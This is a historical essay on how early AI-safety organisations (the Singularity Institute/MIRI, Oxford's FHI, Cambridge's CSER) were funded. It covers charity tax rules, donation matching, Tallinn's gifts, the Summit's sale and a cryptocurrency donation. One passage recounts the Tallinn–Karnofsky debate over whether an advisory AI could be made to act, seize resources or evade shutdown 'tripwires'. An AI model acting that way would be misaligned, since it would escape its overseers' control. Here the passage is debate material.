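Yudkowsky also said he cared so much about CFAR's success because he knew of no good way to increase the institute's funding without people interested in rationality. He had spent years trying other ways to expand the institute before Less Wrong began to work. Muehlhauser agreed that such people were more useful on average than those who came through an interest in the singularity, but he listed Thiel and Evans, two of the institute's largest donors, among the exceptions. Many of the smaller donors had come from the rationality community.

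### The public support test

Small gifts also helped the institute pass the public support test, which separates public charities from private foundations. The test has several versions. *Implementation of Form 990* (2011), the IRS's final rules for the period, sets out the one that matches the institute's own description.

1. The charity adds up its support over five years, the year in question and the four before it. Support includes gifts and investment income. It does not include ticket sales for events that serve the charity's purpose, so most of the Summit's income made no difference.
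2. It works out 2 per cent of that total. This is the most that it can count as public support from any one donor over the five years, and a husband and wife count as one donor. The limit does not normally apply to money from governments or from other publicly supported charities.
3. It adds together all the gifts up to that limit and divides by total support. The charity passes if the result is at least one third.

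Suppose a charity receives $3,000,000 in total support over five years, all of it from individuals. Each donor then counts for at most $60,000. The table shows the result when the charity has three large donors and when the largest of them gives much more of the money.

| | Broader support | Narrower support |
|---|---|---|
| Largest donor | $1,000,000 | $1,900,000 |
| Second donor | $400,000 | $400,000 |
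| Third donor | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Small donors together | $1,400,000 | $500,000 |
| Counted from the three large donors | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| Public support | $1,580,000 | $680,000 |
| Share of total support | 52.7% | 22.7% |

The charity has the same income in both columns but passes easily in one and falls short in the other. The charity with narrower support would need about $440,000 more from small donors to reach one third. At the threshold, with three large donors, every dollar from small donors allows about $2.66 from the large ones. Someone could give $12,000 a year for five years and still count in full as a small donor. The programmer who gave $130,000 in 2012 would be well over the limit in this example.

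A charity that gets between 10 per cent and one third of its support from the public can still qualify, but it has to explain on its tax return why it should count as publicly supported, according to the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*. It must show that it keeps trying to attract new public support. The tax authority also considers how far above 10 per cent the charity is, how many people support it, and whether its board represents the public or a few donors. In a hypothetical example in the official rules, an orchestra receives $400,000 of its $520,000 in support from two people. Its public share is only 27 per cent, but it passes, partly because of its fundraising campaign and a board drawn from the local community.

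The institute would have had a mixed case. Its regular drives were good evidence that it was seeking public support, and the rules make some allowance for charities in specialised fields that interest few people. But a board made up mostly of large donors would have counted against it.

A charity with less than 10 per cent public support cannot use this second route. A charity that passes in one year keeps its status for the next, even if it fails that year. If it fails for two years in a row, it becomes a private foundation. In the second year it must file a different return and pay tax on its investment income, and from the third year all the rules for private foundations apply. Its donors may also be worse off, since the IRS's *Audit Technique Guide For Public Charities* notes that higher limits apply to gifts to publicly supported charities.

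The institute was worried about the test. An appeal that a Less Wrong reader quoted in 2011 said that it was "running short on public support" and that small gifts allowed it to accept more from its major supporters. The appeal gave the 2 per cent limit and both thresholds correctly, but it gave the period as four years, which was wrong or out of date. The tax authority had switched to five years in temporary rules of September 2008, and the final rules apply to every tax year that began in 2008 or later. The mistake is easy to make because the tax authority's own guide for auditors still describes the four-year calculation. The appeal also said that the law "prohibits" too much support from big donors, but a charity may take any amount from one person if it accepts the consequences for its status.

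### Would the matching donors have given anyway?

When the summer 2011 challenge opened, a Less Wrong reader doubted that about 20 of the institute's regular donors had money to spare but would give it only if somebody else gave the same amount. The reader asked what the donors would do with the money otherwise, and whether they had all signed an agreement to spend it on a giant party.

The objection matters because the institute told donors that a match would "double your impact". If the match is counterfactual, meaning that the matching donor would otherwise have kept the money, a $100 gift brings the institute an extra $200. If the matching donor would have given the money anyway, the same gift brings only an extra $100.

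One of the matching donors replied that he had changed his plan after reading the objection, though he thought the old one had been nearly as good. He had budgeted $1,100 that he did not expect to need, and his employer, Microsoft, would match whatever he gave. If the challenge raised only 80 per cent of its target, he would give 80 per cent of the money and spend the rest on a party he would not otherwise have had, with photographs as proof. Each dollar from a reader would then bring in two more. His pledge was about 1 per cent of the matching fund, so it is weak evidence about the rest.

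Another backer had emailed the organiser the terms of a pledge and signed the message with a cryptographic key. The signature proves who made the pledge, but not what the backer would have done without the challenge.

Another person replied by citing the tax rule. The rule is a good reason to value small gifts, and it could make a large donor's offer truly conditional if the institute could not safely accept the money without more public support. This explanation applies much better to Thiel and Tallinn than to the summer 2011 backers, who pledged about $6,600 each on average and most of whom probably counted as small donors under the rule.

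A further reply modelled a donor whose satisfaction from spending money equals the number of dollars spent, and whose satisfaction from giving equals the cube root of the dollars the institute receives. Each extra dollar given therefore matters less to the donor than the one before. The commenter calculated that this donor would give $1 alone, but about $1.41 if somebody else matched each dollar. The commenter compared total satisfaction instead of the satisfaction from the next dollar, and the correct amounts are about 19 cents and 27 cents. In both calculations, the donor gives 41 per cent more with matching than without it.

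Under this model, a match can be sincere, but the sincere part may be small. The commenter's donor gives the first dollar outright and offers only the extra 41 cents as a match. If the donor put the whole $1.41 into a matching fund, about 71 per cent of it would have reached the institute anyway. The model also assumes that the donor enjoys the other person's dollar as much as their own, even if that person would have given it regardless.

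Other readers defended the challenge as a way to get attention. It created an event that people could discuss and link to, and it let the backers encourage others and be seen supporting a cause they admired. A time limit and a progress bar prompt people to act, and meeting a target early makes a charity look successful. One reader objected to phrases such as "Now is your chance" but donated anyway. Another felt uncomfortable because the donation form already had $1,000 filled in.

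The drives give some reason to side with the sceptic. Evans backed every match whose backers are known, and most of the winter 2012 backers had backed an earlier one. People who give this regularly would probably have given something without a challenge. Even if the backers were sincere, each match had an upper limit and each drive reached it, so a donor's gift was doubled only if the drive would otherwise have fallen short. If the donor had stayed out and others had still filled the drive, the institute would have lost that gift but none of the matching money.

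### Whether matching raises giving

A match can still be useful if it persuades other people to give more. The economists Dean Karlan and John List tested this in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007). They sent fundraising letters to about 50,000 past donors to an American political charity and offered a match to a random two-thirds of them. The offer raised the share of people who gave by 22 per cent and the money raised per letter by 19 per cent. Matching each dollar with two or three dollars worked no better than matching it with one.

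If the summer 2011 challenge had the same effect, other people would have given about $105,000 without a match, and the match would have added about $20,000, far from doubling their donations. The extra $20,000 would still be a worthwhile gain for the institute if the backers meant to give their $125,000 anyway. Less Wrong readers may have responded differently from people who received a letter in the post, since they could watch the total rise and argue with the backers.

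Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul found a possible drawback of matching in *Matched Fundraising* (2011), an experiment with people who had attended the opera in Munich. Some letters said only that a donor had already given a large sum, while others offered the same sum as a match. On average, people gave more of their own money when the letter just announced the gift. A match may lead some donors to give less because they count the large donor's share as part of their own contribution.

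The institute's unmatched drive of winter 2011–12 is the closest thing to a test of matching on its own supporters. It raised $143,049 from 101 donors, while the matched drive of the previous summer raised $250,000. But $125,000 of the summer total came from the backers who funded the match, so other donors gave $125,000, less than the winter drive raised without a match. Some of the backers may have had little left to give four months after the summer drive, and some may have been among the 101 winter donors.

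## University centres and Jaan Tallinn's gifts, 2005–2013

In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and futurist, gave Oxford University more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. The gift established a school of research institutes, now the Oxford Martin School, and a small part of it funded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). For comparison, the Singularity Institute ended 2005 with about $95,000.

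Nick Bostrom had to ask for that part. According to Asterisk, he heard about Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, and made his case to the university's development office. FHI staff also tell a story that Oxford seated him next to Martin at a dinner for its biggest donors. In both accounts, FHI began because one rich man was interested in the future, much as the Singularity Institute did.

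Brian and Sabine Atkins had supported Yudkowsky directly and stopped when their own finances failed, whereas Martin endowed a school that made grants for several years at a time. The Institute for the Future, an American research group, reported that the school would have £3 million a year indefinitely. FHI received money through the school for another two years after Martin died in June 2013.

### What FHI received

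Sandberg lists FHI's main sources of money in its final report:

| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Martin's school, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Martin's school, programme on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| A private donor to the same programme | – | £225,000 |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £760,000 |

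The first grant comes to roughly £200,000 a year, about 7 per cent of the school's endowment income. According to Sandberg, the school provided 60 per cent of FHI's funding up to 2016, and Amlin and private donors provided 20 per cent each. These shares add up to 100 per cent without the European Union's grant for work on human enhancement, for which he gives no figure, so they must cover only the largest sources.

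The Oxford Martin School has published two dates for the end of its support, 2012 in *The Future of Humanity Institute* and 2015 in *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). Both can be right, because the earlier date refers to direct funding and the second grant went to a separate programme on the impacts of future technology, which Bostrom also directed from the same offices. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed FHI's daily operations, told the philosopher Nick Beckstead that the programme's money would last until August 2015 (Beckstead, 2014, *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*). Beckstead worked at FHI himself by then, and he warned readers that he might have asked easy questions.

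Yearly budgets are harder to find. FHI published some in its early reports, and Less Wrong readers copied them into the comments on Sotala (2011), *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*. FHI's budget was £203,665 in its first year, which began in November 2005, and £263,113 in its second.

The £135,815 that FHI reported spending from its second-year budget probably covers only part of the year, which would explain the unspent money that one reader asked about. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* dates the report with this figure to July 2007, four months before the budget year ended.

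For the year to September 2009, FHI reported that about half of its budget came from Martin's school and about half from "a few visionary philanthropists". It listed the gifts without naming the individuals:

| Donor | Gift |
|---|---|
| Philanthropist 1 | £161,308 |
| Bright Horizons Foundation | £46,072 |
| Philanthropist 3 | £13,435 |
| Philanthropist 2 | £9,392 |
| Others | £780 |

The gifts add up to £230,987, which implies a total budget of about £462,000. One anonymous person gave 70 per cent of the donations, or about 35 per cent of the budget. That person and the school together supplied about 85 per cent of FHI's money, so FHI did not have a broad base of donors despite being at Oxford. Small gifts came to almost nothing. Americans who wanted to give had to donate to a separate organisation and write in FHI's name, and one Less Wrong reader gave up for that reason.

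By spring 2014 FHI had an annual budget of about £700,000, which paid nine researchers, two project managers and an administrator. More than 80 per cent came from two large projects, the programme on future technology and the work for Amlin. Sandberg's totals for the two grants support that share, since they average about £600,000 a year over the grants' full terms.

Most of the rest came from the investor Alexander Tamas, who paid for a fellowship for the AI safety researcher Daniel Dewey until the summer of 2015. Tamas may be the donor of the £225,000 in Sandberg's list. Ó hÉigeartaigh put the full cost of a researcher at about £77,000 a year, so that sum would have paid for about three years, roughly the time from Dewey's arrival in 2012 to the end of the fellowship.

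### How much of it paid for work on AI

Very little of FHI's early money went to AI research. The European project required work on cognitive enhancement, meaning drugs and other ways to improve people's thinking, and this was FHI's main subject for its first few years.

FHI's publications had the same emphasis. Sotala counted 59 citations to the 22 journal articles that FHI highlighted for 2008 to 2010, and 39 of those citations were to one paper on cognitive enhancement. FHI listed three events that it had organised in those years, two about cognitive enhancement and one about governing under uncertainty.

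The change began in 2009, when Bostrom started writing a book about threats to human survival in general. The chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, which he published in 2014. FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI in January 2011. Later that year it hired Stuart Armstrong to work on technical AI safety, and then Dewey.

Amlin's funding, which began in 2013, had the opposite effect. Insurers tend to rely on the same few mathematical models of catastrophes, and the company wanted to know whether an error in one of them could make many firms fail at once. Sandberg calls the work useful but "not a natural fit".

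If a tenth of FHI's work in 2006–07 concerned AI, it spent roughly £26,000 on the subject that year. By 2013–14 three of its nine researchers, Bostrom, Armstrong and Dewey, were working mainly on AI. A third of the budget would be about £230,000, or $390,000 at the exchange rate in Beckstead's notes. Both fractions are guesses, and the second leaves out colleagues such as Sandberg who spent some of their time on AI. Even if FHI spent twice the $390,000 estimate on AI risk in 2013, that would be much less than the $1,329,419 MIRI received in contributions.

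### Oxford and the Singularity Institute compared

Sotala made his comparison to decide where to donate. FHI and the Singularity Institute were about the same size in 2008–09. FHI's £462,000 was worth about $711,000, while the Singularity Institute took in about $426,000 in 2008 and $631,794 in 2009. Both had only a handful of paid staff. Bostrom and Sandberg were FHI's only research staff for about half of the period from 2008 to 2010, because one fellow was on maternity leave and another had just arrived.

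FHI produced far more academic work than the Singularity Institute. Besides the 22 articles, its staff wrote 34 chapters for academic books and gave 95 invited lectures and conference talks. Sotala found 15 papers by the institute for the same three years, with one citation in total. But he credited the institute with Less Wrong, which had more than a million visitors by the end of 2010, and with Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, which ran to about a million words. He thought the essays might turn out to matter more than all the papers from both places, but saw no good way to measure that.

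He concluded that FHI's record was much more impressive overall but that the Singularity Institute concentrated more on AI. For a donor who cared only about AI risk, that focus could easily outweigh FHI's stronger record, which included papers on unrelated subjects such as the ethics of memory-enhancing drugs.

An extra gift to FHI without conditions might have paid for research with no bearing on AI. One commenter estimated that hiring a researcher there for two years would cost about $200,000, including office space, travel and benefits. Another looked at FHI's past hires and found that several had worked mostly on subjects such as the philosophy of mind.

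In a comment that Sandberg quotes, a member of FHI, apparently Bostrom, explained why its research was scattered. FHI did not have enough unrestricted money, so "we have to chase academic funding pots", which forced its staff to do less relevant work. He added that it would be unfortunate if private donors saw that work and decided not to give. The scattered research gave donors who cared about AI a reason not to give, even though the lack of their donations was part of the cause.

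### Jaan Tallinn becomes a donor

Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of Skype, told Karnofsky in 2011 that the Singularity Institute had first drawn his attention to the problem of Friendly AI. He used Yudkowsky's essays in argument, and sent Karnofsky one on why it is so hard to state a wish that a powerful machine could safely carry out.

Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, gives a different account, writing that Tallinn first became concerned through his early investment in DeepMind, the London AI company. Tallinn's own account is better evidence because he gave it nine years earlier, when the events were recent. It also fits the dates better, since DeepMind was still a new company in 2011 and Tallinn was already giving to the Singularity Institute in 2010.

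Tallinn looked for objections before he gave. The institute's staff told Karnofsky in February 2011 that Tallinn had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal to its ideas, and had found no one. This account comes from the people whose ideas he was checking, a few days is a short time for such a search, and many of the institute's friends lived in the Bay Area. Still, few donors to any charity seek out arguments against giving.

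By December 2010 MIRI was describing Jaan Tallinn as "a more recent donor". He and Edwin Evans backed its matching challenge that winter. In the announcement, Tallinn said that humanity has only one chance to get the transition to smarter machines right. He said he had found no organisation on his side of the planet that took this as seriously, so he would follow MIRI "across 10 time zones".

Although Oxford is much closer to Estonia than California is, Tallinn may not have known FHI well, or he may have judged that it did not yet take AI seriously enough. FHI's research record at the time would support that judgement. He soon knew more about FHI. In May 2011 he quoted a remark from its January conference on AI, and he was hoping to meet Bostrom the following week. Kahn lists him among FHI's prominent donors by 2020, but the published figures do not show whether he gave it anything before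 2014.

There are few records of Tallinn's yearly gifts to the Singularity Institute. Nobody published how he and Evans divided their $125,000 match of 2010–11. MIRI lists $100,000 from him for the year beginning March 2013, about 6 per cent of its fundraising that year and less than half of what Thiel gave. He evidently gave in between as well, since his total on the public list kept growing. MIRI now credits him with $1,631,447 across all years, of which gifts with known dates before 2014 account for at most $225,000.

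### The exchange with Karnofsky

Tallinn and Karnofsky spoke by phone on 10 May 2011 and then argued by email until late June. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call. They published the exchange as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), which is the most detailed statement of why a major donor of this period gave.

Tallinn said he knew little about the institute's research output. He thought its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem, because the AI developers he met were often unaware of it. He wanted it to go on to build tools that would make AI safer, such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it began behaving abnormally. Like the institute's own staff, he thought it had enough money for its work at the time. He thought more money would be useful if the institute could work out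 how to expand its search for answers.

Tallinn gave mainly because of the size of the danger. He put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster "in double digits", meaning at least 10 per cent. In answer to Karnofsky's wish for commercial products, he compared the situation to a terminal illness, where a patient looking for a cure does not ask whether the research will also produce something to sell.

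Karnofsky compared the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. Tallinn preferred to compare it to defusing a bomb. Amodei doubted that comparison, since there might be no bomb, or one so unlike what they imagined that trying to defuse it would set it off.

Most of the emails concern a kind of AI that Karnofsky thought would make the institute's research unnecessary. He compared it to Google Maps, which suggests a route but does not drive the car. Such a program would work in four steps:

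1. It turns the user's request into a measure of how good any outcome would be.
2. It goes through the possible actions and predicts the outcome of each from a fixed body of data.
3. It scores each predicted outcome.
4. It reports the action with the highest score and stops.

None of these steps lets the program act in the world or rewrite itself. Karnofsky thought it could be dangerous with a greedy or malicious owner, but that such a person would not bother with research on Friendly AI. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning owner who accepted oversight from others, so the institute's work would make little difference in either case.

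Tallinn answered that such a program would not stay an adviser for long, because somebody could add a few lines of code to repeatedly request the best next step and carry it out. He gave the example of a program that keeps requesting which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. He said developers would also be tempted to ask it how to improve its code, since software teams always want more programming talent.

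He was most worried about the second step. A machine powerful enough to predict the world might need enormous resources to answer a hard question, and he wanted to know what would stop it from seizing them. Karnofsky saw prediction as an ordinary calculation. People often work out the consequences of actions without performing them, and he expected a computer to do the same.

Near the end, Tallinn restated Karnofsky's position as at least 99 per cent confidence that the first AI as capable as a human would be of the Google Maps kind, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to build a more dangerous one. Tallinn gave the combination less than 10 per cent just because so many things had to go right, and probably less than 1 per cent after considering other evidence. The arithmetic supports his doubt, since three independent conditions can reach 99 per cent together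 only if each is about 99.7 per cent likely.

But Karnofsky did not fully accept the summary, and his case didn't rest on this program alone. He thought it more likely that specialised AI tools would arrive first and redo the institute's work far better and faster. He also thought there was a strong chance that the whole framing of the problem was wrong. Either would be enough to make the research useless, so his argument did not need all of its parts to be true.

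Even a small chance that the research would matter could be enough for Tallinn's case. Suppose that he was right about a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and that Karnofsky was 90 per cent likely to be right that research done in 2011 would be irrelevant to it. That would leave a 1 per cent chance that the institute was working on something that could affect whether humanity survived, which is very high for a charity with a budget of half a million dollars. The decision would then depend on whether the institute's staff could make progress, and Tallinn offered much less support for that. He said that he had programmed for most of his life and could vouch that the staff were very intelligent and immersed in the problem.

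Tallinn thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that somebody would create an AI with general human abilities within two decades, and Karnofsky did not find this estimate unreasonable.

Neither man changed his mind about the institute. Karnofsky thought they differed mainly over philosophy and how people would behave, and hardly at all over computer science. Tallinn thought their different odds for the Google Maps program were enough to explain the whole disagreement. Karnofsky used the Google Maps comparison again in his critique of the institute a year later.

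In the comments on the Less Wrong post *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, one reader suggested that identifying the problem might be 99 per cent of the institute's value, and that it had already done this. The point is awkward for Tallinn, who had also called this the institute's greatest contribution, because a new donation cannot pay for work already done. His best reply would have been that few people had yet heard of the problem. He knew of only two to five research groups in the world that took safety seriously, and said many more were needed.

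### The Cambridge centre

In 2012 Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with Huw Price and Martin Rees. His founding gift was £60,000 (about $100,000), roughly as much as he gave MIRI in 2013.

At Oxford's prices, £60,000 would have paid for one researcher for nine to thirteen months. The founders used it to set up the centre instead. According to Beckstead, it covered part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time, travel for the senior academics, a website, workshops and a little administrative help at Cambridge. All three founders had other full-time jobs, so FHI in effect lent them Ó hÉigeartaigh, its manager, to do the daily work. He spent 30 per cent of his time on the centre at first, and a further £24,000 later allowed him to move to Cambridge and work on it four days a week.

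The founders hoped to use this small sum to win a large research grant. They applied to the European Research Council, which funds academic research for the European Union, with a plan costing around £5 million, more than 80 times Tallinn's gift. The grant would have paid for a full-time director, eight or nine postdoctoral researchers, a project manager and an administrator. Ó hÉigeartaigh said the application came close to success, but the council turned it down.

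In April 2014, about a year and a half after it was announced, the centre still had no research programme and had not spent all of its seed money. It had a promise of £50,000 a year, probably for three years, but needed another £20,000 a year to employ one researcher. The founders were preparing an application for £1.5 million to a large foundation, which would not decide until November. They had also heard from a foundation that usually pays half the cost of a project. Private gifts could count towards the other half, so a donor's £60,000 might bring in another £60,000.

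This was a slower way to turn a donation into research than giving to the Singularity Institute, which could raise $250,000 in a summer and begin spending it at once. But the institute could not realistically have applied for £5 million from a European research council, and, by then called MIRI, it did not start applying for grants until late 2013. Tallinn was paying for a chance at funding on a scale that private donors had never provided. He was also paying for standing, since the founders wanted the centre to be academically and politically powerful. Ó hÉigeartaigh reported that they were advising policymakers before they had hired any researchers.

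### What the universities gave and what they asked for

University posts paid junior researchers much more than the Singularity Institute did. Less Wrong readers who went through FHI's first report estimated that a research fellow earned around £45,000 and Bostrom about £50,000, or roughly $69,000 and $77,000 at the 2009 exchange rate. By these estimates, Bostrom earned about as much as Yudkowsky, but an FHI fellow earned nearly twice the $36,000 that the Singularity Institute paid Anna Salamon.

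The Oxford name also attracted people, and more than 170 applied for one fellowship at FHI around 2010. FHI staff advised the World Economic Forum, the British Home Office and an American intelligence research agency, and appeared in the media about 100 times in two years. Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute thought the two organisations complemented each other. In his view, FHI supplied credibility and peer-reviewed papers, while his institute was free to do stranger things, such as support a community that had formed partly around Harry Potter fan fiction.

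Oxford charged FHI an infrastructure fee of about £8,000 a year for each researcher, and FHI also had to pay rent. Salary, pension, rent and other essentials came to around £55,000 per researcher, before travel, conferences and management. Research councils had to pay a considerably higher rate to cover the university's full costs, but Oxford usually waived this rate for posts funded by private donors, so a private donation funded more research than a research council grant of the same size.

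Members of other departments sat on the panels that appointed FHI's researchers, so candidates had to make sense to them. Sandberg recalls strong pressure in the early years to write papers that ordinary academics would recognise. He says FHI did the work its grants required and tried to protect some time for the questions it cared about. Bostrom helped by keeping his staff free of teaching. The worst disputes with the philosophy faculty, including the hiring freeze that preceded FHI's closure in 2024, came much later.

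Researchers' freedom to choose their work depended heavily on who paid their salaries. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that in 2014 Bostrom and Dewey could spend almost all their time on what they thought most important, while the other researchers faced "fairly substantial constraints from institutional funders". Tamas, a private donor, paid Dewey's salary, and Martin's school, where Bostrom directed the programme on future technology, paid Bostrom's.

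Grants also ended on fixed dates, and the next one did not always start in time. FHI had recently spent part of its reserves paying two researchers who were waiting for new funding. In late 2012 it advertised a post and found four people it wanted, but could afford only one. It hired another a year later, and a third went to a different project. The Singularity Institute, by contrast, could raise money in a few weeks in those years but struggled to find people who could do the research.

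Donors could also see less of what happened at Oxford. FHI wrote progress reports for its institutional funders, who had asked it not to post them online, so anyone else had to request a copy.

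## The sale of the Singularity Summit and the cryptocurrency gift, 2012–2013

In December 2012 the Singularity Institute sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, a Silicon Valley organisation that teaches leaders in business and government about new technology. The institute gave up its name in the same deal and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) early the next year. About a year after the sale, it received a cryptocurrency gift that it valued at $525,000.

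### What the Summit cost and earned

The first Summit, at Stanford in 2006, was apparently free, since the institute had no programme income that year. The institute first charged for admission in 2007, when the announcement of *The Singularity Summit 2007* offered tickets at $50. Reinhart wrote that the institute began to charge registration fees and accept sponsors in 2008, but he also found programme income from 2007 onwards, all of it from the Summit. His 2008 date can therefore be right only for the sponsorships.

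The $50 ticket included a reserved seat for two days, two lunches and an evening reception. Tyler Emerson, then the executive director, wrote that such an event would normally cost hundreds of dollars, and that the institute had kept the price low to attract a large audience. The 2007 Summit cost $101,577, so it would have needed about 2,000 paying visitors to break even on tickets alone.

By 2012 the ticket price was close to that of a commercial conference. MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012) advertised two-day tickets at $635, nearly 13 times the 2007 price, and said they would soon cost more. The Summit made its first surplus in 2010. The institute's programme revenue was $158,891 that year, $282,134 in 2011 and $295,086 in 2012.

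Growth in programme revenue had slowed to less than 5 per cent by the last year. Some of the 2012 revenue may have been fees for rationality workshops, because the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) ran five that year while it was still partly inside the institute. The Summit's own income may therefore have fallen. At $635 each, 465 tickets would have brought in the whole $295,086. But the Summit usually drew more than 800 people, according to the institute's web page on it, so many visitors must have paid less than $635 or nothing.

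### The sale to Singularity University

Singularity University (2012) announced on 6 December that it had bought the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute brand and the web address singularity.org, which the institute had only recently acquired. The institute agreed to help produce the Summit in some later years and to find a new name. MIRI (2013) announced the new name on 30 January, after what it described as much discussion and market research.

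People had often confused the institute with Singularity University. Ray Kurzweil, who was officially a director of the institute until 2010, was also a co-founder and the chancellor of Singularity University. A commenter on the Less Wrong post *The Singularity Wars* who had read the board's minutes thought that Kurzweil had not known for most of his time on the board that he was a director, because of a misunderstanding with Emerson.

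According to the post, the Summit had always suited the university better than the institute. Yudkowsky used "singularity" to mean an explosion of machine intelligence, while Kurzweil meant accelerating technological change in general. Most of the Summit's speakers talked about whatever technology interested them. One past donor had found it bizarre that the institute gave a stage to people who disagreed with it, and expected to donate more now that it had sold the conference.

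Reinhart had taken the opposite view in 2011, writing that losing the Summit would be "a blow to ensuring a safe future". He valued it partly for the contacts that visitors made. The sale let the event continue, but Singularity University planned to organize it around its own courses, which ranged from energy to medicine and covered AI only as part of one course.

The institute also had a practical reason to sell. Amy Willey, who organised the Summit, married and moved to Michigan towards the end of 2012, according to MIRI. The institute would therefore have needed someone else to run the Summit.

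### The price

Neither side published the price. The institute's tax returns suggest that it was about $1 million and that the university paid in instalments.

The 2012 return shows $332,324 from sales of assets, a heading that was empty in the previous two years. The 2013 return shows another $365,806. The summary figures do not itemise either amount.

A better clue comes from the return for 2014, in data extracted by Civic Intelligence, a website that publishes charities' filings. That year MIRI switched from cash accounting, which counts income when the money arrives, to accrual accounting, which counts it when the charity earns it. The return's five-year table for the public support test gives investment income of $1,000,268 for 2012, whereas the original 2012 return shows only $481.

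The table's entry for 2014 combines interest with the gain or loss on assets sold. If MIRI calculated the 2012 entry the same way and moved it to the new accounting basis, the full price of the Summit and the brand would make up nearly all of the $1,000,268. The first year's receipts of $332,324 fit this explanation, because they are within about $1,000 of a third of $1 million. A second payment of the same size would account for all but about $32,000 of the 2013 figure.

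This is still an inference. The entry could be a clerical error, and the institute had made mistakes on its returns before.

### A fund for a research team

The Singularity Institute put most of the proceeds from the sale into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team", according to its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, said in the university's announcement that he wanted to hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. The sale brought in one-time income, and researchers need pay for several years, so it made sense to save the money for them instead of spending it on rent and existing staff.

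The institute was trying to raise $115,000 that month, and supporters might have assumed that it did not need their money because it had just sold its conference. In its winter appeal, the institute explained that the fund did not pay for daily operations or other programmes.

MIRI had promised to spend the fund from the sale on researchers. At the start of 2014 its accounts classed all of its net assets as unrestricted, so no donor or contract required it to keep that promise.

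Muehlhauser presented the sale as part of a shift from building a movement to doing research. He wrote that the institute had spent 12 years largely on the former, through the Summit, Less Wrong and other programmes, and could now say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He argued that enough qualified people now supported the institute for it to hire researchers, if it could afford them. A year earlier he had said that it was short of both researchers and money.

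He had some evidence from the workshop Mihály Bárász had attended the previous month. Bárász, Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Marcello Herreshoff worked on one mathematical problem, mostly to learn what size of team worked best and whether they could make progress at all. They estimated that their unpublished result was worth one to three papers, and they had at least shown that four people could work together on the subject.

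### Dividing the donors with CFAR

CFAR separated from the institute in the same months, taking another part of its work with it. The two organisations stayed close, and in 2014 they still had addresses in the same Berkeley building.

In its August 2012 newsletter, the institute told donors that their money would help both to finish launching CFAR and to begin building a larger research team. That summer's drive raised $300,000, including matching funds. By December, the institute and CFAR were running separate appeals, so supporters had to choose where to give. One donor gave $650 to the institute and planned to give the same amount to CFAR.

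Yudkowsky told donors that, in the long run, CFAR had to find supporters whose money would not otherwise go to the institute. He expected CFAR's budget to become substantially larger than the institute's, and thought that people who cared mainly about human extinction should then give to the institute.

In the meantime the institute gave CFAR round sums, towards the low end of what Yudkowsky thought justified, because it hoped CFAR would learn to raise its own money. It did not plan to adjust these sums each time someone gave $2,000 to either organisation, so a donor's choice between them would still affect how much money each had, even though they were helping each other.

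MIRI continued to help in a small way after the separation, and its tax return for 2014 shows a grant of $20,000 to CFAR.

### Where the money came from in 2013

MIRI listed its donations from March 2013 to the end of February 2014 by source:

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jed McCaleb, in XRP | $525,000 | 32% |
| Peter Thiel | $250,000 | 15% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $100,000 | 6% |
| Other individuals, with their employers' matching gifts | $690,000 | 42% |
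| Investling, in kind | $89,000 | 5% |
| Credit card and similar schemes | $5,000 | Less than 1% |
| Grants | $0 | – |

Three men gave more than half of the total. Several grant applications were still pending in the spring. The zero excludes Google Grants, Google's free advertising for charities. Most of the $5,000 came from the institute's credit card. If the card paid the institute about 1 per cent of each purchase, as a supporter had estimated in 2012, cardholders must have spent several hundred thousand dollars.

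MIRI calculated that its funding, excluding gifts in kind, had grown by about 75 per cent in a year to about $1,570,000, which implies about $897,000 the year before. It warned that the comparison was difficult after so many changes. Most of the growth came from McCaleb's gift, without which funding would have risen by about 16 per cent. That was still a respectable result in a year when some donors had moved to CFAR.

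### Jed McCaleb's gift

McCaleb was a programmer who had created the file-sharing network eDonkey2000 and founded Mt. Gox, an early bitcoin exchange that he sold in 2011. He then created Ripple, a payment network with its own currency, XRP. He left his main job at the company behind Ripple in July 2013 but remained a director.

The gift came about partly by chance. In CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity*, Muehlhauser said he had decided in late 2013 to accept XRP as well as bitcoin, and had asked McCaleb for advice. McCaleb replied that he had been thinking of giving MIRI some XRP. Muehlhauser had not known that McCaleb was a fan of MIRI's research.

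The gift was the largest single donation MIRI had ever received, valued at the exchange rate on the day it arrived. MIRI (2014) expected that this money and the proceeds of its winter drive would let it start hiring a full-time Friendly AI team that year.

The gift was hard to value in dollars. XRP was the second-largest cryptocurrency by market value, after bitcoin, but its price moved sharply. People used it to pay for transactions and open accounts on the Ripple network, so part of its value depended on whether the network grew. All the coins already existed, and the company planned to distribute 55 per cent of them and keep the rest, so one owner held much of the supply. A charity that sold a large holding quickly might also push down the price it received.

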